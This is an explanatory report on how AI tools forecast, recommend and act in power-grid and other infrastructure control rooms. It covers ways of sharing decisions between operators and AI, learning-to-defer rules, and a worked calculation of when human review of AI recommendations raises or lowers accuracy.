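# Human and AI decision-making in critical infrastructure, and the oversight it requires

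## How AI is used in the running of critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure is the equipment and organisations that supply what a society cannot go long without, such as electricity, drinking water, fuel, transport and communications. United States law defines it as systems and assets so vital that their loss would debilitate national security, the economy, or public health and safety, and other countries define it similarly. An infrastructure company is the organisation that runs the grid, network or plant. Statutes often call that organisation the "operator", but here, as in control rooms, the operator is the person at the console who monitors the system and takes or approves actions.

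Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as distinct from the information technology used in offices. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts as OT any programmable equipment that senses or changes something in the physical world, either directly or by managing other devices that do. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) adopts this definition. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote that guidance with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. OT includes controllers that open valves at a waterworks and systems that trip circuit breakers or set railway signals, so a mistake in it can flood a street or kill someone.

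Infrastructure companies now use AI to forecast, warn, recommend and, in a few places, act. Usually a trained person decides whether to act on the AI's output. It is much harder to establish whether that person improves the outcome than whether they are present.

### A shift in a grid control room

A high-voltage grid must always deliver as much power as its customers draw without overloading any line. The day before, staff forecast demand and generation, then test the resulting schedule against the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to stay within its limits even if any single component, such as a line or a transformer, fails. If the forecast shows an overload, operators can use switching to reroute the power, as *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) describes. They try this before redispatch, which costs more because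 it involves instructing power stations to change their output. At TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, control room teams run security studies, congestion analysis and capacity calculations around the clock, according to IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026).

Grid operators spend much of a quiet shift watching. In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, Ben Kroposki, who directs power systems research at the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), a United States government laboratory, describes what happens when monitoring turns up alarms. The operator works out which failure the alarms point to, recalls a similar case, studies or simulates a response, decides on a redispatch or an operating instruction, and carries it out through the control system. Kroposki takes this sequence from the psychologist Gary Klein's 1993 model of "recognition-primed"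 decisions. According to Klein, experienced people under time pressure recognise a situation as a type they know and mentally test the first workable response, rather than listing options and comparing them. An AI tool that proposes an action therefore does so at the point where the operator would otherwise be remembering one.

Ordinary bad weather can set off a great many alarms. Kroposki puts a flood of alarms at 1,000 an hour, or one every three or four seconds. Nobody can investigate them that fast, so the operator has to guess early which few matter.

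### The Purdue model

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort an industrial site's systems into layers, from the equipment itself up to head office. CISA applies the model to show where AI is used.

| Level | What sits there | An AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators, such as a pressure gauge or a valve motor | Readings supply the data for training predictive models |
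| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers and remote terminal units, which regulate one process | A small pre-trained model inside the controller flags abnormal readings |
| 2: local supervision | The operator's screens and the SCADA system (supervisory control and data acquisition) behind them | A model picks up early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that oversee a whole site or region, and the "historians" that store past readings | A model recommends actions to the operator |
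| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate computing | Language models and agents speed up business processes |

According to CISA, predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. This split is current practice more than a rule, and several of the projects below would bring language models into the control room.

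### Older automation and AI

NLR's *Super Intelligence for the Power Grid* ("super intelligence" is the laboratory's name for AI) points out that many parts of the grid already divert power around a fault, or trip a protection device when current surges, with no immediate human intervention. Engineers wrote the rules for these actions in advance. A programmable controller typically runs ladder logic, a set of if-then rules laid out like a wiring diagram. A safety instrumented system monitors a few measurements and shuts the process down when one crosses a set limit. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can read the rule that produced it.

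In machine learning, a program derives a rule from past data instead of a person writing it. The rule can capture relationships too complex to write as a formula, but its behaviour is uncertain in conditions that the data did not contain. Large language models are machine-learning systems that take a request in ordinary language and generate a reply. Their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same request can produce different replies. An AI agent is software that uses such models to make decisions and then initiates actions itself, such as running a simulation or sending a command.

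United States law defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set. CISA accordingly classes ladder logic and some safety instrumented systems as AI that does not learn, so a decades-old shutdown system could count as AI. A narrower definition is more useful for thinking about oversight. It covers learned models and optimisation programs that search thousands of options and give the operator an answer. In both cases, the operator receives a proposal without enough time for anyone to retrace how the system produced it.

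### In service, on trial, proposed

In late 2026 the AI inside grid companies mostly forecasts and sorts. A few tools recommend actions on the network, and fewer act.

Forecasting is the most settled use. ERCOT, the company that manages about 90 per cent of the electric load in Texas, had two machine-learning tools in service according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One predicts how much charge the state's batteries hold, and the other predicts the demand of large customers that can vary their consumption. Both forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead, update every hour, and average the results of seven different models. A tool to catch errors in market prices was still in development; the rule-based check it would replace could leave some errors undetected for more than six months. Language models that would read grid measurements and suggest emergency steps,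 such as cutting off some customers to keep power on for the rest, were only a possibility. ERCOT partly attributes the slow pace to the difficulty of explaining what a model has done. It also lists scattered and incomplete data, staff whose training is in power engineering, and security standards that restrict cloud computing.

That inventory is more than a year old, which is a long time in this field, but a newer statement from a larger grid company is consistent with it. PJM, which coordinates the grid across a large part of the eastern United States, uses a tool called HyperQ to review applications to connect new power plants. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer describes most other uses, from planning outages to assessing transformers, as things AI could do (Khan, 2026).

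The California ISO, which runs the state's grid, has gone further with agents, though the account comes from the firm that sells them. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro reports that a group of agents goes through the next day's requests to take equipment out of service every night. The agents process more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, whereas analysts used to spend about 40 hours reviewing the requests for each day of outages. The reviewers see the evidence and make the final decision. Khuhro gives no error rates, so the figures show that the requests are read faster, but not whether the reviewers now catch more problems or fewer.

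TenneT uses a tool called GridOptions in its control room to recommend switching changes that relieve congestion. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* counts it among the first AI-based decision-support tools in a grid control room, and notes that these tools still only assist operators, with context and recommendations passing one way from tool to operator. NESO, which runs Britain's electricity system, surveyed products of this type and found them confined to test environments or limited control room support. The two accounts are compatible if GridOptions counts as limited support.

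Swissgrid, the Swiss grid company, says its Optimizer decides how much control energy (power held ready to correct a mismatch between supply and demand) the grid needs, picks the cheapest offers and activates them automatically, while operators keep an overview. The task is narrow and repetitive, which is probably why it is among the first that a grid company would hand over.

Language models that advise the operator in real time are still laboratory work. NLR is developing an alarm assistant called SEA-IT and eGridGPT, which connects a language model to a simulated copy of the grid. In Kroposki's demonstration, SEA-IT filters the alarms, reports that transmission lines are overloading, and gives the operator a yes-or-no prompt to re-run the power-flow calculation, then another to redispatch. In Britain, NESO's *The Volta programme* presents a set of innovation projects meant to bring AI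 into the control room, including one with Tapestry, the Alphabet venture that also worked on HyperQ.

Even regulators are less clear about how far any of this extends to water and gas. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that on 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. Known uses in the state include predicting outages and finding overgrown vegetation in drone pictures. The commission adopted a definition of AI nearly identical to the broad one in federal law, so the inventories may include a lot of old automation.

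### Why people stay in the decision

Grids get into trouble on unusual days. In February 2021, record cold pushed winter demand in Texas to 69 gigawatts. Kroposki gives 57 gigawatts as a typical winter peak and 67 as an extreme one. A model trained on earlier Texas winters would have had few similar days to learn from. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) lists extreme cases missing from the training data as one obstacle to using AI in grid operation. ERCOT partly addresses this with an additional deep-learning forecast for some kinds of extreme weather. Human operators may never have seen such a day either, but they can reason from how the equipment works and call the power station.

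Kroposki's list of future control room functions includes automation "especially in emergency condition". There is a case for this, because operators have the least time in an emergency. But emergencies also give the model the fewest relevant examples to learn from, and much of the difficulty in dividing the work between operator and model comes from this conflict.

People also have knowledge that never reaches the software. An operator may have heard by phone that a crew is working next to a breaker, or may remember that the breaker sticks in frost. ERCOT describes much of its own data as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access.

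Someone must also have the authority to give orders and be accountable for them. Khan rules out autonomous operation of the grid and calls the operator's discretion "more important than ever". CISA holds that humans remain responsible for physical safety whatever tools they use. Choi raises the difficult question of certification, which NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, requires of the people who run it.

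These are good reasons to have a person there, but they do not show that the person catches the errors. When someone asked Khuhro's panel how to guard against events that a model misses, part of its answer was that the human in the loop provides a second line of defence. However, CISA warns that people who lean on AI can miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it, and can lose the skill to run equipment by hand. If CISA is right, the human check is weakest when the model has missed something. *Automation bias* is this tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it misses, without adequate checking. *Rubber-stamping* is approving outputs without a check that could have changed the decision, and a yes-or-no prompt in the middle of an alarm flood makes it easy.

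### The overloaded line

One example can carry most of the problems of oversight. The figures in it are invented, but grid companies face the situation regularly.

Two power lines, north and south, feed a city. Lightning knocks out the north line, and its power shifts to the south line, which now carries 10 per cent more than it can carry continuously. The south line heats up and sags. In about fifteen minutes the protection equipment will disconnect it, and its load will shift to smaller lines, which may also fail.

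*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes several remedies available to the operator: changing the network's topology (the pattern in which its parts connect), redispatching generators, curtailing wind or solar production, and storing energy. Changing the topology is attractive because it requires no payments to generators, as *GridOptions tool real world day ahead congestion management using topological remedial actions* stresses. At a substation, the lines meet on heavy conductors called busbars. Opening the coupler between two busbars separates the lines on one from the lines on the other, which changes how power divides across the network. The drawbacks are extra switching and time spent away from the grid's normal arrangement.

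Good switching plans are hard to find by hand. A network with 100 possible switching actions has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, and NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation* reports that manual methods become more complex when two or three actions are combined. So the company uses an AI tool to search for plans. Within a minute, the tool recommends opening the coupler at one substation, which should bring the south line down to 93 per cent. Its second recommendation is to turn down one power station and turn up another, which is slower and costs money.

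The recommendation to open the coupler is sound if the data are correct. But if a line that the plan relies on went out of service for repair that morning and the database does not show it, the screen would look the same, and opening the coupler would overload a third line.

The overload in the example can also be forecast a day ahead, which leaves hours to check. GridOptions works on that longer timescale. Control within minutes is still a research problem, which *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* addresses in a benchmark.

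The proposal to open the coupler is a *recommendation*, an action that takes effect only if a person accepts it. Because the operator must approve the action first, there is a *human in the loop*. There would be a *human on the loop* if the tool opened the coupler itself while the operator watched and could intervene, as with Swissgrid's Optimizer. An *override* is the operator's decision to reject, change or reverse what the AI proposed or did. The *fallback* is the automatic or manual procedure that replaces the AI when it is wrong or unavailable, which here might be a written redispatch plan.

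Two rates describe what the operator contributes. The *correction rate*, *c*, is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator replaces with a right action. An operator who spots the missing line and rejects the coupler plan, but then chooses another switching plan that also fails, has not made a correction. The *false override rate*, *f*, is the share of right recommendations that the operator replaces with a wrong action, for instance by distrusting a sound plan and choosing a redispatch too small to relieve the line. *Complementarity* means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone.

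Under the European Union's AI Act, a *provider* is the body that develops an AI system and a *deployer* is the body that uses it, so a grid company that builds its own tool can be both. The Act defines a *safety component* as a part whose function is to protect people or property, or whose failure endangers them. The overloaded-line tool is not clearly a safety component, because its bad advice does harm only if an operator accepts it.

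## Dividing each decision between people and AI

By the time the operator in the overloaded-line example sees a plan to open the coupler, software has collected the measurements, calculated the overload and searched for a remedy. The operator then approves or rejects the plan. Calling the whole decision "human" or "automated" hides this division of work, so it helps to break the decision into stages.

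*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a decision into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Software can do none, some or all of the work at each stage, and one system can automate some stages more than others.

| Stage | Mostly manual | Mostly automatic |
|---|---|---|
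| Gathering information | The operator reads meters and phones substations | Software collects measurements and filters alarms |
| Analysing it | The operator runs a power-flow study | Software predicts which line will overload, and when |
| Choosing an action | The operator devises a plan | Software picks a plan |
| Acting | The operator sends the switching command | Software sends it |

The overloaded-line tool gathers and analyses data automatically, shares the choice of plan with the operator, and takes no action without approval. Automating the early stages limits what the operator can check later, even though it moves no equipment. If the network diagram on the operator's screen comes from the same database as the plan, both will show the wrong status for the line that is out for repair. The operator can then judge the choice of plan but cannot check the facts behind it.

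Parasuraman and colleagues would set the degree of automation at each stage mainly by its effect on human performance, and then by the automation's reliability and how much harm a bad outcome would do. They put human performance first because automation changes the operator's job as well as shrinking it, and can add coordination work. Researchers dispute how well such models predict that effect. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators of complex systems do. The four stages are still a good checklist for finding out who does what, but they are a weaker basis for forecasting how a particular control room will perform. A company has to watch its own operators to learn that.

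### Four ways to share a decision

Arrangements for sharing a decision differ most in what happens if the operator does nothing.

When the AI recommends and a person approves, the action goes ahead only if the operator says yes. The operator checks the proposal against other information before answering. This arrangement suits actions that are hard to undo, as long as the situation can wait. It typically fails when the operator lacks the time or information for a real check and rubber-stamps the proposal. A sound plan can also be delayed while the operator deals with a different alarm.

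When the AI acts and a person may veto, the action stands unless the person objects. Some systems announce an action and go ahead after a countdown. Others act at once and leave the operator to stop or reverse the result, which is roughly how Swissgrid's Optimizer buys control energy. A veto works for frequent, small, reversible actions. It typically fails because nobody uses it in time. The operator has to watch closely while having little to do, and people are bad at that. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, warns that people cannot stay aware of a system's state by watching passively, and that being less actively involved may slow their response in an emergency.

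The AI can also handle the clear cases and pass the rest to people. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, give online content moderation as a common example, in which a model catches obviously prohibited posts and moderators decide the ambiguous ones. In a control room, this would suit high-volume work such as sorting alarms. However, the operator receives only the difficult cases, without having seen what led up to them. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a paper on air traffic management, points out that someone who takes over from automation under stress must understand both the situation and how the automation was handling it. That may take longer than handling the case without automation, so one typical failure is a late handover. The other is that the software gets a seemingly clear case wrong and no person sees it to catch the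 mistake.

A more laborious option is for the person and the AI to judge independently. The operator records a judgement before seeing the software's answer. If the two agree, the work proceeds. If they disagree, the case goes to a supervisor or a second engineer. This suits slow, consequential decisions, such as whether to allow two pieces of equipment out of service on the same day. The operator has to do a full analysis every time and resist looking at the software's answer first.

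When an operator and an AI both judge the same case, the typical failure is a shared mistake. Suppose each is wrong in 10 of 100 cases. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in about 1 case. If a faulty database that both use causes 3 of those errors, in the same cases for each, both are wrong in about 3.5 cases, and in most of those they will probably give the same wrong answer. Using two judges helps much less than it appears to unless they also rely on separate information.

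An automatic rule for merging the two answers would cost less than a supervisor. Researchers have combined the judgements of volunteers and a neural network in this way to identify supernovae in telescope images. But Nalisnick and colleagues cite a result by Peng and others showing that no fixed rule, apart from trivial ones, can guarantee performance at least as good as that of the worse of the two parties, even when each party's stated confidence is accurate on average.

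### Bounded autonomy

In a fifth arrangement, the AI acts alone but only within fixed safety limits. Engineers decide which actions it may take and how far it may go, and a separate device that uses no AI blocks anything beyond that. For example, an AI that runs a water company's pumps might vary the pressure within a set range, while a mechanical relief valve releases any pressure above the upper limit. This arrangement suits actions that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Most of the human work is done beforehand, when engineers have to predict which limits will be safe. The arrangement typically fails when the AI causes harm while staying within the limits, either because conditions have changed since the limits were set or because many small permitted steps add up.

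*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) extends this idea to infrastructure in general under the name "bounded autonomy" and distinguishes four modes of oversight.

| Mode | What people do | Where the authors would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Nothing in routine operation | Balancing load within milliseconds, or stopping a cascade of electrical failures |
| Human on the loop | Supervise, and take over if necessary | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
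| Human in the loop | Approve each action before it happens | Restoring service or reconfiguring a network |
| Human in command | Set goals, limits and the points at which the AI must escalate | Crises and disaster recovery |

They accept more autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time, and where people keep authority over high-consequence and strategic decisions. For the engineering, they draw on two recent documents from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, one on non-AI safety functions for equipment that AI controls and one on how to verify that people can take control.

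The scheme recommends full automation for time-critical tasks and human approval for high-consequence ones, but some tasks, such as stopping a cascade of failures, are both. Sharma and Pursiainen permit automation there if the system's design and safeguards assure safety, which leaves engineers with the hardest part, working out how to assure it. They base the scheme on law, standards and crisis research but don't test it, and their worked applications are mostly robots that inspect infrastructure such as pipes and pylons. Applying the scheme to control room software is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

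Their most useful suggestion is that one system can run several modes at once, or switch between them. A grid company could let software adjust a battery automatically while still requiring human approval for the coupler. Switching adds a burden, though, because the operator must always know which mode is on. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* develops patterns for passing the initiative between operator and AI in both urgent and less urgent congestion. These patterns are interface proposals based on observation and design work, and they don't show that operators perform better with the interface.

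### Learning to defer

An AI that handles the clear cases needs a rule for identifying them. The simplest rule is a threshold, such as sending a case to a person whenever the model's confidence is below 90 per cent. *Learning to defer*, a branch of machine learning, instead compares how well the model and the person are likely to do on each case. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) gives a short history of the field, from work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 to Mozannar and Sontag's formal treatment in 2020.

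A deferral system has two parts: a model that answers, and a router that decides whether to use the model's answer or ask the person. If *x* is everything the software can observe about a case, the best rule is to pass the case on when

P(the person is right, given *x*) > P(the model's best answer is right, given *x*).

Suppose the model is 70 per cent confident in its answer. The router should pass the case to the operator if the operator would be right in 85 per cent of such cases, but leave it with the model if the operator would be right in only 60 per cent. A rule that sends the operator every case where the model is less than 90 per cent confident would pass the case on either way.

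This version of the rule counts every mistake as equally bad. An infrastructure company would have to multiply each chance of error by the harm the error would do, and add the harm from the delay while the person decides.

Both sides of the comparison are estimates, and the person's performance is harder to estimate. A person can beat even the best possible model of *x* by knowing something outside *x*, such as that a crew is working next to the breaker. Such knowledge is a large part of the reason for having a person involved in infrastructure decisions, but the router receives only *x*, so it cannot tell when the operator has it. Nalisnick and colleagues show that delegation moves the burden of calibration to the router. A calibrated forecaster who reports 80 per cent confidence is right 80 per cent of the time, and the router must be calibrated finely enough to identify the cases where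 each party is better. This becomes harder as the person's expertise grows, and impossible when the person relies on information that the system cannot observe.

Deferral can also fall short when the AI and the person each have half of the facts. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows this with an artificial task involving two yes-or-no facts and four possible answers. The model is given one fact and the expert the other, so neither can work out the answer alone. In the simplest case, where the two facts together settle the answer and all four answers are equally likely, each is right half the time. Someone with both facts would always be right, but no way of routing cases between the model and the expert removes all the errors. The overloaded line has this structure, since the software has the power flow data and the operator knows about the crew. It is better there for the operator to review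 a recommendation from the software, because that at least brings the two together.

People's reliability also changes during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly called healthy, fell from 82.74 per cent in the early morning to 71.70 per cent in the late morning. A router that learned from their average performance over the day would send them too few cases early and too many later. Mou and colleagues give the router a running record of whether the person's recent answers were right, which improved overall accuracy in tests on images, chest X-rays and hate speech. The experts in those tests were simulated, although the drift in the image test followed the records of real annotators.

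In a control room, the obstacle would be incomplete records. The router learns only from cases that it passed on and that someone later verified, but when an operator rejects a switching plan, often nobody finds out whether it would have worked.

### How often models guess

The other side of the comparison depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to its errors, which it often isn't for general-purpose language models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, tests this with factual questions in areas including law, health and engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that always declined when it did not know would score zero.

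In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. In late October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

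A more accurate model may be worse at abstaining. In the current results of this test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79 per cent. Its net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) is 67, so it gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Argon gets only 48 right, but it gives about 2 wrong answers and leaves roughly 50 questions unanswered. Argon is the better choice if a wrong action is dangerous and people have time to handle the cases it leaves unanswered. It would not help in an alarm flood of 1,000 alarms an hour, because people would still have about 500 an hour to investigate, which is far too many.

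The rate also depends on the effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 4 per cent at medium effort and 11 per cent at high effort, so a company that raises the effort to get better answers may also get more guesses. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the problem to benchmarks that reward guessing over abstaining and so reinforce overconfidence during training.

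These figures come from factual questions, and a model that guesses about case law might still be reliable about overloads. They do show that a company cannot assume its model will flag uncertain answers, and has to measure this on its own cases, including some with faulty data. The company can also test whether a decision stays the same when someone reorders or rewords the options, which Artificial Analysis now scores models on. Optimisation programs, such as one that searches for switching plans, need a different test. They may report no uncertainty because the plan is correct for the network recorded in the database, even though the real network may differ.

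### Choosing an arrangement

Time should come first, because it can rule out a human decision whatever the other considerations. A person can make the decision only if

time available > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act.

The time available runs from the first sign of trouble to the last moment when action can still prevent the harm. If the first remedy might fail, the company must reserve enough time for the fallback. It should measure the times on the right-hand side with its own operators in a simulator, during a busy shift, and use the slow results. If the company planned with average times, the operator would be too late in a large share of cases.

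The full procedure has four steps, which the company repeats for each type of action.

1. Compare the times. If they do not fit, neither approval nor a veto will protect anyone, and people have to make their decision earlier, by approving a plan or a set of limits in advance.
2. Ask whether someone could notice a wrong action and undo it before it does harm. If so, a veto may be enough. An operator can restart a pump, but nobody can recall sewage from a river.
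3. Consider the worst plausible outcome. The more severe it is, the stronger the case for approval in advance, a second independent judgement or narrower limits.
4. List what the operator can find out that the AI cannot. If the list is empty, approval adds delay without adding a check, and the company should provide a separate source of information or stop counting the approval as a safeguard.

### The overloaded line with 15 minutes and with 30 seconds

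The times below are illustrative. The first column is the original example. In the second, the overload is much heavier and the south line will trip in 30 seconds.

| Step | With 15 minutes | With 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 0:30 | 0:10 |
| Understand the situation and the plan | 2:00 | 0:30 |
| Check and decide | 4:00, including a call to the substation | 0:20, with no call |
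| Act and confirm the result | 1:00 | 0:15 |
| Total | 7:30 | 1:15 |
| Time left | 7:30 | None: 45 seconds too late |

Fifteen minutes is enough time for a person to decide. Suppose the fallback, redispatch, takes 6 minutes to work. If the operator opens the coupler and it does not help, redispatch can start 7.5 minutes in and finish with 1.5 minutes to spare. A veto after the fact is too weak because the operator can close the coupler again but cannot undo a blackout, which could be severe, if a third line has already tripped. The substation staff can provide independent information because they know which lines are out for repair. These conditions favour having the AI make a recommendation that the operator must approve, after calling the substation.

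The calculation also sets a deadline. Redispatch must begin by minute 9, and opening the coupler takes a minute, so if the substation has not answered by minute 8, the operator should abandon the coupler and redispatch. Without a deadline, a careful operator could spend all 15 minutes checking.

If there are only 30 seconds to act, the line trips before the operator has understood the alarm. The tool can't help either, because its search can take up to a minute. Someone has to prepare the response beforehand. Several times a day, the company's software could calculate what to do if the north line fails, and an operator could check the plan and arm it. If the line then fails, a simple automatic device carries out the plan.

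The choice of action should also change. Opening the coupler is risky when nobody has time to confirm which lines are in service. Discharging a battery on the city's side reduces the power the city draws through its lines, whichever of them are working, and engineers can cap how much the battery delivers. If the battery relieves the south line enough to extend the time available from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, the operator can then decide about the coupler as usual.

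### Is human approval always the safest choice?

The case for requiring human approval of every AI action is that a mistake does no harm if the operator rejects it. Approval also keeps authority with an accountable person and lets the operator use knowledge that the software lacks. This argument is strong when doing nothing is safe, there is enough time to decide, and the operator has a separate source of information.

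Requiring approval, however, works only if waiting is safe. In the 30-second case, waiting for approval guarantees that the line trips. Sharma and Pursiainen allow full automation for such cases, where people are "physically too slow to act". Even with enough time, an operator can reject or delay a sound plan. To judge whether the corrections outweigh these errors and delays, a company has to measure the correction rate and the false override rate.

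The argument that some decisions are too fast for people justifies automatic action, but not necessarily AI, because a relay with a fixed rule is fast too and an engineer can read the rule. The argument does not apply to most of the AI now in control rooms, which works hours or a day ahead. Companies also partly create the time pressure themselves. If a company runs its lines closer to their limits because software can react quickly, it removes the time a person would have had to decide.

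The hardest emergencies are both fast and unfamiliar. The AI has little relevant training for them, and Sharma and Pursiainen note that stress and information overload degrade human judgement too. Neither requiring human approval nor letting the AI act alone is safe in these cases. A simple fallback that puts the equipment into a stable state without first diagnosing the problem is better protection, as when a relay disconnects a line before it is damaged. Air traffic control has no such fallback because aircraft cannot stop in the air. Its safety depends on keeping them far enough apart that a controller still has time to decide.

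## Working out whether human review improves the decision

Review makes decisions more accurate only if the operator corrects wrong recommendations more often than they override right ones. A company can calculate whether this is the case from the AI's accuracy, the correction rate *c* and the false override rate *f*.

Let *q* be the probability that a recommendation is right. A reviewed decision can turn out right in two ways. Either the AI is right and the operator does not replace its plan with a wrong action, which has probability *q*(1 − *f*), or the AI is wrong and the operator corrects it, which has probability (1 − *q*)*c*. Adding the two gives

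accuracy with review = *q*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *q*)*c*.

Without review, accuracy is simply *q*, so review helps only if

(1 − *q*)*c* > *qf*.

Suppose an operator corrects half of the wrong recommendations (*c* = 0.5) and wrongly changes 2 per cent of the right ones (*f* = 0.02). The table shows the results for 10,000 recommendations from AIs of different accuracy.

| AI alone | Wrong plans corrected | Right plans spoiled | Accuracy with review | *c* needed for review to help |
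|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 180 | 93.2% | 0.18 |
| 95% | 250 | 190 | 95.6% | 0.38 |
| 98% | 100 | 196 | 97.0% | 0.98 |
| 99% | 50 | 198 | 97.5% | Impossible |

The same operator raises accuracy from 95 to 95.6 per cent with one AI and lowers it from 99 to 97.5 per cent with another, because a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. Review breaks even when the AI's accuracy is *q* = *c*/(*c* + *f*), where *c* is the share of errors the operator corrects and *f* is the share of right answers the operator wrongly overrides. Here that is about 96.2 per cent. With an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time, even an operator who caught every error would lower accuracy, correcting 100 of every 10,000 plans and spoiling 198. Review would help only if the false override rate fell, and with *c* still at 0.5, *f* would have to be below about one in 200.

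The formula treats every decision as right or wrong, so a company has to decide how to count delays. If an operator approves a sound plan too late for it to work, that should count as a false override, since the operator has in effect replaced the plan with doing nothing. The formula also treats *c* as fixed, although people may check less carefully as an AI improves. If they do, the bottom rows of the table make review look better than it is.

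### Rates from real reviewers

Medical studies give some idea of real values. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) tabulates seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and then made a final decision. The counts are detailed enough to calculate both rates. Two of the studies make a useful contrast.

| | Knee MRI (simulated AI) | Colorectal endoscopy (real AI) |
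|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| AI alone (*q*) | 80.2% | 72.9% |
| Correction rate (*c*) | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| False override rate (*f*) | 0.20 | 0.055 |
| Clinicians with the AI | 77.3% | 80.2% |

The radiologists who read the knee scans corrected two thirds of the AI's errors, but they also rejected a fifth of its right answers. Right answers were four times as common as wrong ones, so the radiologists' review lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points compared with the AI alone. The endoscopists corrected well under half of their AI's errors, yet their review raised accuracy by 7 points. A company that measured only the correction rate would have rated the radiologists as the better reviewers. Both AIs made far more errors than a grid company would tolerate, so these rates do not apply to a control room. To find out whether review improves decisions there, a grid company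 would still need to measure both how often operators correct the AI's errors and how often they reject its right answers.

### Weighting errors by their cost

Accuracy counts a needless pump restart and a blackout as one error each. To weigh them, let *L* be the harm done by an AI error that the operator fails to correct, and *W* the harm done by a wrong override. Review then pays if (1 − *q*)*cL* > *qfW*, or in other words if

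*L*/*W* > *qf* / ((1 − *q*)*c*).

If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, with *c* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.02, the right-hand side is 0.0198/0.005, or 3.96. Review is still worthwhile if an uncorrected AI error does at least about four times as much harm as a wrong override. If the AI is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the error must do at least about forty times as much harm.

Ratios that high are plausible. Suppose a wrong override does 1 unit of harm and an uncorrected AI error does 100. Over 10,000 recommendations, the AI alone would make 100 errors and do 10,000 units of harm. With review, 50 uncorrected errors and 198 wrong overrides would do 5,198 units. Review would therefore nearly halve the harm even though it lowers accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

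The ratio can also be reversed, even within one system. Suppose an AI watches a fuel pipeline for leaks and recommends either running it or shutting it down. When the AI recommends running, a wrong override interrupts supply for a few hours, while an uncorrected error lets fuel escape, so review is likely to help. When the AI recommends a shutdown, the harms are reversed. A wrong override keeps a leaking pipe running, while an uncorrected error only causes a needless shutdown. Requiring approval for shutdowns therefore probably does more harm than good, unless most of the alarms are false, which can easily happen when real leaks are rare. The company should do the calculation separately for each type of recommendation.

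In the overloaded-line example, the ratio may be close to one. A redispatch that is too small lets the line trip, which could be as bad as following a faulty plan. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, an operator with these rates would make a blackout more likely. Ordering a sufficient redispatch is not a wrong action, so it does not count towards *f*. The company still pays for it, and should include that cost and the operator's time when it decides whether review is worthwhile.

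### Better than the AI, the person, or both

Suppose an operator working without AI is right 90 per cent of the time. Paired with the AI that is right 99 per cent of the time, the operator reaches 97.5 per cent, much better than the operator alone but worse than the AI alone. Paired with the 95 per cent AI, the operator reaches 95.6 per cent, slightly better than either alone, so only this pairing achieves complementarity. In the knee MRI study, the radiologists did slightly better with the AI than without it, but the AI alone would have done better than the two together.

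Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call an improvement over the person working alone "human augmentation" and complementarity "human-AI synergy". Augmentation is easy to achieve when the AI is the stronger of the two because, as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, the person can always follow the AI's advice. That makes it hard to say why the person should be involved, apart from legal and ethical reasons.

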